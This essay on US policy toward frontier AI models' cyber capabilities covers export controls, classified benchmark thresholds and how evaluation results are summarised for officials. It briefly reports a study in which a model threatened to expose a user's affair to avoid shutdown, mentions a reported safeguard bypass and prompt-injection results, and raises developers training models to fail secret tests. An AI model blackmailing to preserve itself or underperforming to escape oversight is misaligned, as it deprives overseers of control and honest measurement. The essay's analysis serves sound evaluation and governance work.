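Marginal risk also doesn't explain why the release of GPT-5.5-Cyber went ahead. Mythos 5 was offline on 22 June, so OpenAI's model had fewer close rivals than it would have had two weeks earlier, and its marginal effect was, if anything, larger. The best defence of its release is that only vetted defenders could use it and the extra ability would help them find and repair flaws.

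### The first model at a new level

An administration official told Axios in June that other models weren't national security threats because they did not surpass "the bar that Mythos set", and that any model at or above that level would have to go through the administration. Fable 5 was the first model of this class on general release, and according to Fox Business, officials had told Anthropic that it would be the first test case for the 2 June executive order, which set up voluntary testing.

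A prediction based on this explanation turned out to be largely right. The government stepped in when OpenAI prepared to release GPT-5.6 to the public, and a source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI therefore had no general exemption. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) note in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that GPT-5.6 Sol seemed to lag slightly behind Mythos 5 on a key cyber benchmark, so the government wasn't waiting for a model to match Mythos 5 exactly.

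GPT-5.5-Cyber's treatment is harder to explain, because the model had passed the bar if the bar was CyberGym. The official may have had other tests in mind, such as those on building attacks, or may have cared only about public releases. OpenAI says it had worked with CAISI on testing before release, so the government may have looked at the model even though it didn't object publicly. But Anthropic also gave the government access to Fable 5 before its release, and says it received explicit approval.

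The companies' descriptions may have helped shape the standard officials applied to each model. In April Anthropic said that Mythos could wreak havoc in the wrong hands, and in June it described Fable 5 as a "Mythos-class model" with safeguards. OpenAI presented GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly as a tool for repairing software, though it also claimed a record score. Officials told Politico they were baffled when a chief executive who had compared his technology to a nuclear bomb wouldn't take it down over a known flaw.

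Officials can reasonably take a developer's warnings seriously, since the developer usually knows its model best. But if the company that gives the clearest warning gets the strictest treatment, its competitors will learn to describe their models more mildly. We can't tell how much the descriptions affected the treatment here, because Mythos 5 also did very well on harder tests.

### Relations with the administration

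Anthropic and the administration were already on bad terms. In March the Defense Department had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Sacks had accused Anthropic of using fear to win favourable regulation. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), an official said that everybody had called Anthropic a "bad actor" and that those who had argued for giving it a chance now felt let down.

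Sacks and a White House official said the Pentagon dispute had nothing to do with the export controls. Some evidence supports this. Bessent had worked to re-engage the company in the spring, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). The government also didn't object to Fable 5 before its release, despite having several chances, and it lifted the controls after 18 days. If hostility had been the main cause, we might expect an earlier objection and a longer ban.

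However, it would be surprising if the history had no effect. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber abilities of all frontier models, including other companies', but the government acted against only one. Officials also talked at least as much about Anthropic's attitude as about its model. They complained that the company wasn't taking them seriously, and one source told Axios that the solution might be for everyone to feel "safe, secure and happy".

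Officials can legitimately consider how much they trust a company. They had about a day to judge a technical claim, and a company's record of telling the truth and fixing problems is useful evidence when there is no time to test its safeguards properly. Its politics and its manner on the phone are not useful evidence, but the available accounts, most of them anonymous, don't let us tell how much each of these factors influenced officials.

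### No written standard

The government had published no rule, so nobody can check whether it applied one consistently. Mayer Brown, a law firm that advises companies on export controls, found that the June letter was the first to treat an AI model itself as controlled technology and the first to require a licence for every foreign person regardless of country. The firm suggests that the Commerce Department could publish the technical features that concern it, so that developers would know the limits. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada has sued to overturn the directive.

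The lack of a standard allowed the other possible causes to influence how the government treated Anthropic, but it didn't itself cause the stricter treatment. Critics quoted by Roytburg and Nolan warn that an informal system with no published criteria or right of appeal makes it easy to favour one company over another. This criticism is fair whether or not the government favoured anyone in June.

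There was no agreed way to judge the bypass either. Anthropic has since proposed scoring such techniques on how much ability they add beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they work for, how easily someone could turn them into an attack, and how easy they are to find. Amazon's technique would score low on the first two by Anthropic's account, but officials who thought it gave access to the full model would have scored it high on both. With a shared scale, both sides would have known what to test, though this wouldn't have ended their disagreement.

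### Which differences the scores can justify

If CyberGym were the only evidence, the government should have treated Mythos 5 and GPT-5.5-Cyber alike. Their scores are close, the test conditions may have differed, and OpenAI's model scored higher.

Officials could still have good reasons to treat models with similar scores differently. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, unlike GPT-5.5-Cyber, were meant for the public, which is enough to justify more caution about them. It is also defensible to treat Fable 5 more strictly than GPT-5.5, because the model behind Fable 5 was much better at building attacks. That argument depends on the bypass giving access to this ability, and the public evidence for that is weak.

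Cooperation may explain why Anthropic received an order and OpenAI received a request. OpenAI agreed to a limited release before its launch, so the government did not need an order. The two sides dispute whether Anthropic would have agreed if given more than 90 minutes and a description of the problem.

The treatment of Mythos 5 is the hardest to justify. It was the closest match to GPT-5.5-Cyber in both score and access, and the reported bypass had little bearing on it. Suspicion about one foreign partner could justify removing that partner, or perhaps pausing access abroad, but it doesn't explain why American operators of critical infrastructure lost the model for two weeks while OpenAI was expanding its own programme. The exemption of 26 June largely solved this problem, and no published account explains why the first letter didn't include it. The simplest explanation is that the government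 rushed. It went from Jassy's call to worldwide controls in little more than a day, and Axios' sources said it had chosen a blunt measure in a hurry.

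## The American order on covered frontier models: how thresholds separate similar models

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 ten days before the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Claude Fable 5. The order set up voluntary government testing of the most capable models. A model counts as a "covered frontier model" if its cyber ability is above a secret threshold. Any such threshold will sometimes separate two equally capable models, and we can calculate how often.

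### The text of section 3

Section 3 of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave officials 60 days to complete two tasks. For the first, the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had to "develop and maintain a classified benchmarking process" for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and set the threshold for a covered frontier model. But the NSA director makes the determination and has to consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA.

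That phrase could refer to the threshold, the decision about each model, or both. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) interprets it as both. The order doesn't define advanced cyber capabilities or specify whether a score above the threshold automatically leads to designation.

The second task was to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether a model under development is covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and help select "trusted partners" for early access. In the order's text, the 30 days run before the developer plans to release the model to those partners, so the public may have to wait longer. News stories often describe the 30 days as running before release. An earlier draft asked for up to 90 days, according to a Politico report cited by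 SiliconANGLE (2026).

Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. But this clause limits only section 3, and section 5 preserves agencies' existing legal powers. The order therefore didn't stop the Commerce Department from requiring an export licence for Fable 5.

Just Security argues that the administration couldn't lawfully have created a licensing system without a statute. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) argues, in effect, that it didn't need a statute, because the controls on Anthropic are an implicit threat to any company that refuses to cooperate. This is plausible, but we don't know what would happen to a company that declined to take part.

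Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, noted in a post quoted by Breaking Defense (2026) that a developer can't decline the designation, even if it declines to give access. In practice, the NSA can hardly test an unreleased model without the developer's help, so his point matters most for models already on sale.

### What officials have built since August

A White House official said the framework was complete by the 1 August deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The public has not seen it. The order requires secrecy only for the benchmarking process, but Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details.

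Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from unnamed sources. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the framework covers closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and pose a national security risk, but defines neither term clearly. Companies are supposed to submit nearly launch-ready versions. During the review, the government logs access to the model in detail, and the developer's employees may face limits on using it. Open-weight models seem to be exempt, although some are close to the American frontier.

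It is also unclear whether the companies agreed to the arrangement. Nolan reports that those at a White House meeting on 4 August did, but a week later Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) noted that no participant had publicly described a final agreement. Reviews may not have changed much at first, since Semafor expected the framework to mirror evaluations already under way (*White House silent on public release of its AI framework*).

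In late August, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but didn't say which companies were participating (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed which models the framework covers as an unanswered question.

The government doesn't appear to have publicly designated any model since then. However, officials have to share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so the NSA could have designated a model without telling the public or even the company that built it.

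Outsiders also have fewer public test results to compare with the secret ones. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found in November that CAISSI, the former CAISI, had stopped publishing its research. The *CAISI Letter* from Senator Budd's office (2026) had earlier cited reports that the centre was told to stop.

### How often equal models get different results

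Suppose a test measures ability with a normally distributed error, and let z be the number of standard errors by which a model's true score exceeds the threshold. The chance that its measured score is also above the threshold is Φ(z), the cumulative normal distribution. If two models have the same true score and the test measures them independently, the chance that they end up on different sides is:

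$$P(\text{different}) = 2\,\Phi(z)\,\bigl[1 - \Phi(z)\bigr]$$

The factor of two is there because either model could be the one above the line. Take a threshold of 75% on a test with a standard error of 2.5 points, which is roughly what 300 pass/fail tasks would give:

| True score of both models | Standard errors above the threshold | Chance that each is designated | Chance that only one is designated |
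|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 77.5% | 1 | 84% | 27% |
| 80% | 2 | 98% | 4% |

The last column is the same for models one or two standard errors below the threshold.

The test can also lead the NSA to designate the weaker of two models but not the stronger. If one model is half a standard error above the threshold and the other is half a standard error below it, there is a 10% chance of this error and a 48% chance that the NSA would classify both models correctly.

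Giving both models the same tasks makes it somewhat less likely that the threshold will separate them. If their task scores were as closely correlated as those of Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on Toptal's coding test, two equal models exactly at the threshold would get different results 36% of the time instead of 50%. However, an unrepresentative set of tasks could then misclassify both models at once.

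These errors affect only models near the threshold. But when one model is near the line, its closest rivals probably are too.

### Margins, repeated tests and judgement

Under the order, wrongly designating a model can delay its developer by up to 30 days, and only if the developer takes part. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a bill that would make the consequences of a wrong designation much more serious. Developers of covered models would have to submit them to the NSA for 30 days, which could be extended by another 30, and could generally deploy them only after following the agency's recommendations.

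If officials are most worried about missing a dangerous model, they can add a safety margin by setting the cut-off for designation 1.64 standard errors below the threshold. They would then catch a model whose true score is exactly at the threshold 95% of the time, and two such models would get different results only about 10% of the time. But two models with true scores at the new cut-off, about 71% in our example, would still get different results half the time.

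Testing on four times as many independent tasks would halve the standard error. Two models at 77.5% would then be two standard errors above the threshold instead of one, and the chance of different results would fall from 27% to 4%. More testing would not reduce that chance for two models exactly at the threshold.

Repeated tests also need a rule about which result counts. If a developer could resubmit a model until it scored below the threshold, a model whose true score was one standard error above the threshold would have a 50% chance of escaping designation within four independent attempts. The request for nearly finished versions should limit this, as would averaging the results of all attempts.

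A graded response makes each mistake less serious. The order allows access for "up to" 30 days, so the government could ask for 10 days with a model just above the threshold and 30 days with one far above it. The access periods for two equal models would then usually differ by 10 or 20 days at most. More steps would put more pairs of models on different sides of a line, but that seems a good trade for smaller differences.

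Officials could also have people review close cases. If they decided automatically only when a score was more than 1.64 standard errors from the threshold, two models whose true scores were both exactly at the threshold would get opposite automatic results only 0.5% of the time. There would still be an 18% chance that one was decided automatically and the other went to review.

Reviewers can consider evidence that a single score leaves out, such as tests of whether a model can build attacks, the strength of its safeguards and who will have access. They can also favour a company they like. Written reasons would make such favouritism easier to detect, as would requiring reviewers to assess close rivals together. A graded response with review of close cases is probably better than any of these remedies alone.

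### The argument over secret tests

There are good reasons to keep the test tasks secret. Campus Technology points out that detailed benchmarks for cyberattacks could help malicious actors evaluate or improve their own systems. In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) criticizes the order but accepts that secrecy stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect.

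Secrecy also makes it harder to train a model for the test. Developers usually want high benchmark scores, but one that wants to avoid designation may want a low score. If it knew the tasks, it could train the model to fail them without removing the underlying ability. It might also tune a model to score just below a published threshold.

Outsiders can't check a classified benchmark for mistakes. OpenAI's audits found serious faults in public coding benchmarks that many people had used for months, and far fewer people can check a classified one. The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and applies it. Hickok adds that the order doesn't require an unclassified summary for Congress or give any role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies.

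A developer also has little chance to contest a result. It may not know its score, the threshold or the margin of error, and section 5(c) of the order creates no right enforceable against the government. If a rival's similar model wasn't designated, the developer couldn't tell whether the reason was chance, a real difference in ability or favouritism.

Most of the arguments for secrecy apply much more to the tasks than to the rest of the system. The government could publish the number of tasks, the typical standard error, the rule for close cases and the number of models it has designated. It could also give each developer its own result privately. Nobody could learn how to attack a computer from this information. There is even less reason to hide the voluntary framework, since the framework mostly covers matters like confidentiality and the choice of partners.

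The Federation of American Scientists proposes that federally funded research centres with security clearances, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as outside assessors. These centres don't depend on AI developers for money and already have secure facilities. Using them would answer the objection of Representative Josh Gottheimer, the bill's sponsor, that outside testers lack the capacity and clearances to replace government reviews. But the centres depend on defence contracts, so they would be less independent of the NSA's parent department than of the companies, though still much better than no outside check.

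### Why company levels don't translate

AI developers also set their own thresholds. In September 2026, OpenAI put GPT-6 Astra at its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. In the 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

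Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers significantly helping people with basic technical training make known weapons, and CB-2 covers significantly helping expert teams make new weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes. Knowing that a Claude model is below CB-2 therefore doesn't help an official compare its cyber ability with Astra's.

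Different companies' labels for the same danger can also be hard to compare. "Critical" is the top level of OpenAI's scale, but another company's top level may describe a weaker or stronger ability. The companies run different tests and attach different safeguards to each level.

They may also require different amounts of evidence. Suppose a cautious company assigns a level unless it is 95% confident that the model falls short of it, while a second company assigns the level only when it is 95% confident that the model has reached it. The first would give the label to a model exactly at the threshold 95% of the time, and the second only 5% of the time. If they tested that model independently, their labels would differ about 90% of the time, and the model would usually look more dangerous under the first company's label only because that company was more cautious.

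An official comparing two companies' models should therefore ask for results on the same tests, and treat each company's level as information about what that company has promised to do.

### Duties that depend on rivals

Some company policies make a developer's duties depend on its competitors' actions or progress. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, Anthropic's willingness to delay a dangerous model depends on whether the company has a significant lead.

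The argument for such clauses is based on marginal risk (see the previous section), and a company that holds back also loses customers. But the company itself judges whether the rival's model is equal, and it benefits from deciding that it is. If several companies have clauses like these, each can cite the others' releases as a reason to relax its own rules.

A lead is also difficult to measure. In September, GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by two points on Epoch AI's index, which amounts to less than two months of progress. If the errors in the two scores were independent and of the usual size for that index, Astra could have been anywhere from about three months behind to six months ahead. With evidence this uncertain, a clause about a "significant" lead is open to a wide range of interpretations.

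These clauses can also treat equal models differently because of timing. The first company to release a dangerous model has to meet its full requirements, but a company that releases an equal model a month later may be able to cite the first model as a reason not to meet all of its own.

The American framework may have a similar problem if "state-of-the-art" means close to the best model available. A model could then drop out of coverage because a rival developer released a better one, even though the first model was as dangerous as before. Officials would also have to estimate the better model's score. If the errors in the two scores are independent and equal in size, the standard error of the gap between them is about 41% larger than that of a single score. Setting the threshold at a fixed level of ability would avoid both problems.

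### Compute, revenue and signatures

Other rules classify models by the amount of computation used in training rather than by test results. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. California's SB 53 uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations and places additional duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

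A developer can estimate training compute and revenue before it trains a model, and measuring them again will give nearly the same answer. Whether the rule covers a model therefore largely doesn't depend on chance, but both measures are only rough indicators of danger. A company that reaches the same ability with a third of the compute may escape the rule every time, as may a small company with a very capable model. Training compute also doesn't reflect how much a model gains from a larger token budget after release.

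The separate White House accord on AI safety applies only to the companies that signed it, regardless of how their models score. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the White House said that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December. These companies all have the same deadline, while a company that didn't sign has no duty under the accord even if its model is better.

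Compute and revenue seem most useful for deciding which developers must submit to testing. Test results can then determine how strictly to treat each model, and a clearly dangerous model should face review even if it cost little to train.

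## What policymakers are shown and how they read it

Government officials who classify AI models rarely see the test data, whatever rule they use. They see other people's summaries, which often leave out the details needed to interpret a score.

### What reaches an official

The most detailed public document is usually the developer's system card, but few officials have time for more than its first pages. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 opens with a summary made up mostly of judgements in words. For example, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", and the passage gives no number for either term. The summary also compares the new model mainly with Anthropic's earlier models, so it is little help to an official comparing two companies.

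Posts by government institutes are shorter and come from a source with less stake in the results. In the short summary that accompanies its GPT-5.5 post in its list of posts, AISI describes the model as the second to complete one of its simulated cyberattacks from start to finish. This is true, but an official who reads only the list won't learn that GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts.

Companies also brief officials privately. In June, Amazon's chief executive told the White House about the way around Fable 5's safeguards (see the section on June 2026). Private briefings are fast and let officials ask questions, but outsiders can't check the claims and competitors can't respond to them.

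Press reports reach the most people, including legislators. In 2025, Anthropic researchers gave several models access to a fictional user's emails, which showed that he planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* reports that the result made headlines and came up in Congress. Most of the coverage didn't stress that the researchers had repeatedly tried to make the model commit blackmail. The test showed that the model could commit blackmail under pressure, but it couldn't measure how often a model would do so in ordinary use.

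### How a result changes on the way to the news

Details can disappear before a journalist is involved. On 22 September, Anthropic published a system card and a launch post for Claude Opus 5.5. Both discuss prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page. According to the summary in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Opus 5.5 matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt injection test reported. In the next sentence, Anthropic warns that the model is more likely than previous models to follow some malicious instructions. Anthropic also notes that it tested the model as an agent without the extra safeguards that customers get.

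The launch post says that Opus 5.5 is "more resistant than Opus 5 to prompt injection". It links to the system card and says that the model still has limits, but it leaves out the warning, the test conditions and the tests on which the two models had similar results.

News reports shorten results further. Three reports on Claude Mythos 5.2 describe the same result on CVE Rediscovery, Anthropic's test of finding known software flaws. They are a Help Net Security report, *Anthropic Upgrades Claude Fable and Mythos Models With Faster Coding, Lower Costs* (2026) by the Indian technology site CIOL, and *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* by Business Today.

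| Report | What it tells the reader | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Help Net Security | Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of 1,829 published flaws and Opus 5.5 found 81.3% with its safeguards off, a relative increase of 10.2% | The confidence intervals |
| CIOL | Mythos 5.2 found 10.2% more flaws than Opus 5.5 and 14.4% more than Mythos 5.1 | Also both pass rates, the number of flaws, the fact that they were already public, and the safeguards |
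| Business Today | Mythos 5.2 found more flaws than earlier models | Also every number |

None of these reports is false, but CIOL's readers can't tell whether the increase was from 81% to 90% or from 9% to 10%, and Business Today's can't tell whether it was large or small.

All three also leave out a less flattering result. Astera's *Anthropic представила Claude Fable 5.2 и Mythos 5.2*, a Russian trade report, mentions another Anthropic evaluation on which Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 were roughly equal. This is weak evidence because Astera doesn't name the evaluation, but a briefing that cites only the first result may overstate the difference between the two models.

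The flaws were already public, so a model may remember them. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes a smaller Anthropic test with 21 known bugs. Researchers asked the models about the bugs without showing them any code. Claude Opus 5 and later models recalled eight to ten of the ten bugs disclosed by the end of 2024, but at most one of the 11 newer ones. Mythos 5.2 found 15 of the 21 bugs when it had the code, including five of the nine that no model had recalled. The model can therefore find bugs it doesn't seem to remember, but nine bugs are too few to show how much memory helps. If CVE Rediscovery includes many older flaws, memory may have raised both models' scores.

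### Six misreadings

Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI*, a guide for policymakers, recommends asking what exactly someone is claiming, what they tested, and what evidence connects the two. The guide's example is a model that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Concluding from this alone that the model reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert would be a mistake, because that also takes common sense and adaptability. The six misreadings below all make a similar mistake.

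A pass rate is easily mistaken for a probability of harm. Mythos 5.2's 89.6% is the share of the flaws in one test that it found. The expected number of successful attacks depends on much else:

$$\text{expected successful attacks} = N \times a \times s$$

Here N is the number of attempts at misuse, a is the share that get past the safeguards, and s is the success rate of those attempts against real targets. A pass rate helps us estimate only s. If there are 1,000 attempts, 5% get past the safeguards and 20% of those succeed, there will be 10 successful attacks. A new model that raised the success rate by a tenth, to 22%, would increase that number to 11, but a filter that let through 10% of attempts would increase it to 20. A low pass rate doesn't necessarily mean there will be few successful attacks, because N may be very large.

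The second misreading is to treat a higher rank as a large lead. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* says the new models are leaving GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon behind on many benchmarks. Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6 Astra by 4.4 percentage points on the coding benchmark FrontierSWE v2 (69.9% to 65.5%), but by 35.1 points on RoboDojo, which tests control of a simulated robot (64.9% to 29.8%). To interpret a ranking correctly, readers need the size of the gap, its uncertainty, and the date of the comparison, since OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra eight days after Fable 5.2 came out.

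Two models with "no significant difference" between their test results may still differ. Anthropic's summary for Opus 5.5 describes its election integrity results as slightly lower than those of Opus 5 but within the margin of error. These results don't show whether the new model was slightly worse. An official should ask how large a difference the test could have missed (see the section on coding tests).

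Even models with equal scores may not be interchangeable. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three AI Models Agree on Just One of 121 Potential Code Flaws* reports that the security company Echo had Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model GLM-5.3 check the same three software packages. Only one of the 121 possible flaws was flagged by all three. Each model ran only once, so some of the disagreement may be random variation between runs. Still, a government that scans its software with only one of several similar models will probably miss flaws the others would have found.

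People also mistake a first success for reliable ability. GPT-5.5 completed the simulated attack in two of ten attempts, which showed that it could succeed but not that it usually would. *Why AI evals need to reflect the real world*, by Chowdhury and Kumar, gives the example of Devin, a coding agent with impressive demonstrations and benchmark results that performed unevenly when people tried it themselves. An unreliable model can still be dangerous because an attacker may be able to keep trying.

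When an index gap between open and closed models is converted into months, the result depends on the date of measurement, though it can look like a fixed lead. Suppose an open model has just matched a closed model that is four months old. If no new open model comes out for three months, the measured lag will grow to seven months. A strong new open model could then immediately cut it to two. A four-month lag therefore doesn't predict when open models will match today's best closed model.

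Finally, a model tested without safeguards differs from the product customers use. In Anthropic's agent tests without production safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model the company evaluated. This matters for judging what could happen if someone got around the safeguards. A company can also change the product without changing the underlying model by adjusting its filters. According to Help Net Security, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, and Anthropic says its safeguards are just as robust, though a capability score can't confirm that claim.

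### How well non-specialists understand evaluations

For *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people at nine organisations between February and April 2026, apparently seven in technical roles and five in policy. All the policy interviewees said that officials need clear takeaways because they have little time to piece together technical details. The policy interviewees also all wanted to know who had reported a result.

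The group was small, and the interviews were partly about a tool the researchers had built. The interviews show what policy readers say they need but didn't test whether those readers interpret scores correctly.

Other evidence is anecdotal. News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) says lawmakers are "still learning" about evaluators' work and its pitfalls. In Stulberg and Khandelwal's guide in *Tool School*, Stulberg, who uses AI models for work, says the score tables in launch announcements are almost impossible to read without training. The guide also shows how quickly such training goes out of date. It covers releases up to March 2026 and lists SWE-bench Pro among the most relevant benchmarks, but OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of that benchmark in July.

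Experiments in other fields tested understanding directly. In *Using Natural Frequencies to Improve Diagnostic Inferences* (1998), Hoffrage and Gigerenzer asked 48 doctors how likely a patient with a positive test was to have a disease. The doctors answered correctly in about 10% of cases when the information was in percentages, and in about 46% when it was in natural frequencies, which are counts such as "8 of every 1,000 women".

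Counts would probably help with AI results too. A reader can see how small the test was from "two of ten attempts" but not from "20%". The benefit may be smaller here, though, because the doctors had to combine several probabilities, which is harder than reading a single pass rate. Counts also don't show whether the tasks resemble real attacks.

Policymakers may also misread words such as "low" and "unlikely". Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014), in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, asked people in 24 countries what probabilities they understood from sentences in reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). People typically gave numbers closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, but their answers were more accurate when the sentences included numerical ranges. This suggests that officials may read "low risk" in a system card as a higher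 risk than the developer meant. However, the IPCC had defined its terms numerically, and an AI developer may have no number in mind. In that case, it should explain the evidence for its judgement instead of inventing a range.

The participants in those two experiments weren't policymakers. In *How do policymakers update their beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) surveyed policymakers and others at development bank workshops on how they would respond to new studies of aid programmes, and found that they gave too little weight to confidence intervals. The subject was different, but this mistake is the one that matters most when two models have similar scores. The finding suggests that a briefing should explain what an interval means for the decision as well as report it.

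### Obstacles that training can't remove

Even an official with good statistical training can't interpret a result reported without the test conditions. In Anthropic's test with 21 known bugs, Mythos 5 found 11 by reviewing the code. When researchers also told it which rule the software was supposed to follow, it found 20. A report that the model "found 20 of 21 bugs" would be true but misleading if it didn't mention the hint. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) argues that prompt formats, settings and context are part of what a test measures.

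Reuel and colleagues checked how often public results include such details. Of about 50,000 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. Where a developer and an outside evaluator both reported results for the same model and benchmark, the developers' records contained none of these settings, while the outside evaluators' contained 16.6% of them. Some details may be in the original documents but missing from the database, so developers may report somewhat more than these figures suggest.

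Different companies' results are also difficult to compare. In the database, 98.2% of the pairs of models and benchmarks had a result from only one party. Several organisations had reported the same measure in 181 cases, and their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of them. And the American government's testing framework is mostly secret, as Marcus (2026) points out in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*.

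Many of the people who explain results to officials have a stake in them. Abdu and Jacobs (2026) note that evaluations are used for marketing, for governance and as evidence for or against regulation, and that companies selling AI help design them. The Hindustan Times story about Anthropic's "momentum" appeared shortly before the company's expected stock market listing and relied largely on Anthropic's own figures.

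Tight deadlines make these problems worse. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. Officials may have even less time. The decision to restrict Fable 5 took about a day.

Experts sometimes disagree. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger thezvi, accepts Anthropic's judgement that Mythos 5.2 falls short of the company's CB-2 threshold for biological and chemical weapons, but objects that nobody knows what score would have crossed it. In one exercise, graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5, but no team's report scored higher than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic could reasonably see this as modest progress, but without a stated cut-off, outsiders can't check its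 decision.

thezvi does reject Anthropic's conclusion about AI research. METR had estimated that AI was speeding up research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. In the Opus 5.5 system card, Anthropic had looked for a sustained factor of 2. METR's estimate also referred to a different internal model, though thezvi considers it reasonably close to Mythos 5.2 in ability. An estimate of 1.9 with so much uncertainty can't settle whether the factor has reached 2, so thezvi is right that Anthropic can't confidently rule it out. But the estimate doesn't show that Anthropic is wrong either.

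Researchers also disagree about scheming evaluations, which test whether a model secretly works against its users or developers. Transformer reports that AISI criticised many of them in 2025 for relying on anecdotes and lacking control conditions. In June that year, before the criticism appeared, Aengus Lynch, who led the blackmail study, told Transformer that he wanted a shocking demonstration to teach people about the risks. Both points seem right, because a demonstration is good evidence that something can happen, but showing how often or why it happens requires a controlled experiment.

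### Better reporting

Reporting standards are probably the easiest remedy. Reuel and colleagues' tool, Evaluation Cards, collects public results and shows which details are missing. It has a plain-language view for policy readers that explains what a benchmark measures, its main caveat and its intended use. One policy interviewee said the time it saved was "huge", but the researchers haven't yet systematically studied whether it improves understanding.

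The tool flags scores that differ by more than 5% regardless of how many tasks the benchmark has, so it can flag a difference due to chance on a small benchmark and miss a real one on a large benchmark. Adding the uncertainty of each score would help.

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) calls for evaluators to publish the result on each task. Outsiders could then compare two models task by task, such as Mythos 5 and GPT-5.5-Cyber on CyberGym, which companies' totals don't allow. Publishing the tasks would let developers train models on them and might help attackers. An evaluator could reduce these risks by publishing only each task's number and result, but outsiders then couldn't check the tasks for faults.

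A third proposal, from *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), is a short label, like a nutrition label on food, that links to the underlying data. A label would suit busy readers, but one that left out uncertainty would encourage people to rank models by tiny differences. The proposal is about AI's effects on people, so it would need changes before officials could use it to compare dangerous capabilities.

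International agreement could make different governments' results easier to compare. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science brings together government AI institutes. In February 2026, AISI published a post on areas of consensus and open questions, and it published another on best practice after the network met in Seoul in July. The second post still describes open questions, and best practice doesn't bind companies. The network is most likely to help if its members use the same reporting format for their own tests, which they control directly.

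### People who can question the results

Technical staff in government can ask for missing details, repeat a test and explain the result before a decision. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) argue that American law already authorizes more rigorous and continuous evaluation of AI. For example, a 2019 law requires federal agencies to designate an evaluation officer. Legal authority doesn't create expertise, though. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on AI evaluations for the British government, told NPR that people with the necessary skills have usually had some contact with the companies they assess.

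Hiring experts seems necessary for interpreting close results well, but it won't help much unless officials give them time and a say in the decision. The National Security Agency reportedly looked at Amazon's findings in June, but the government still acted within about a day.

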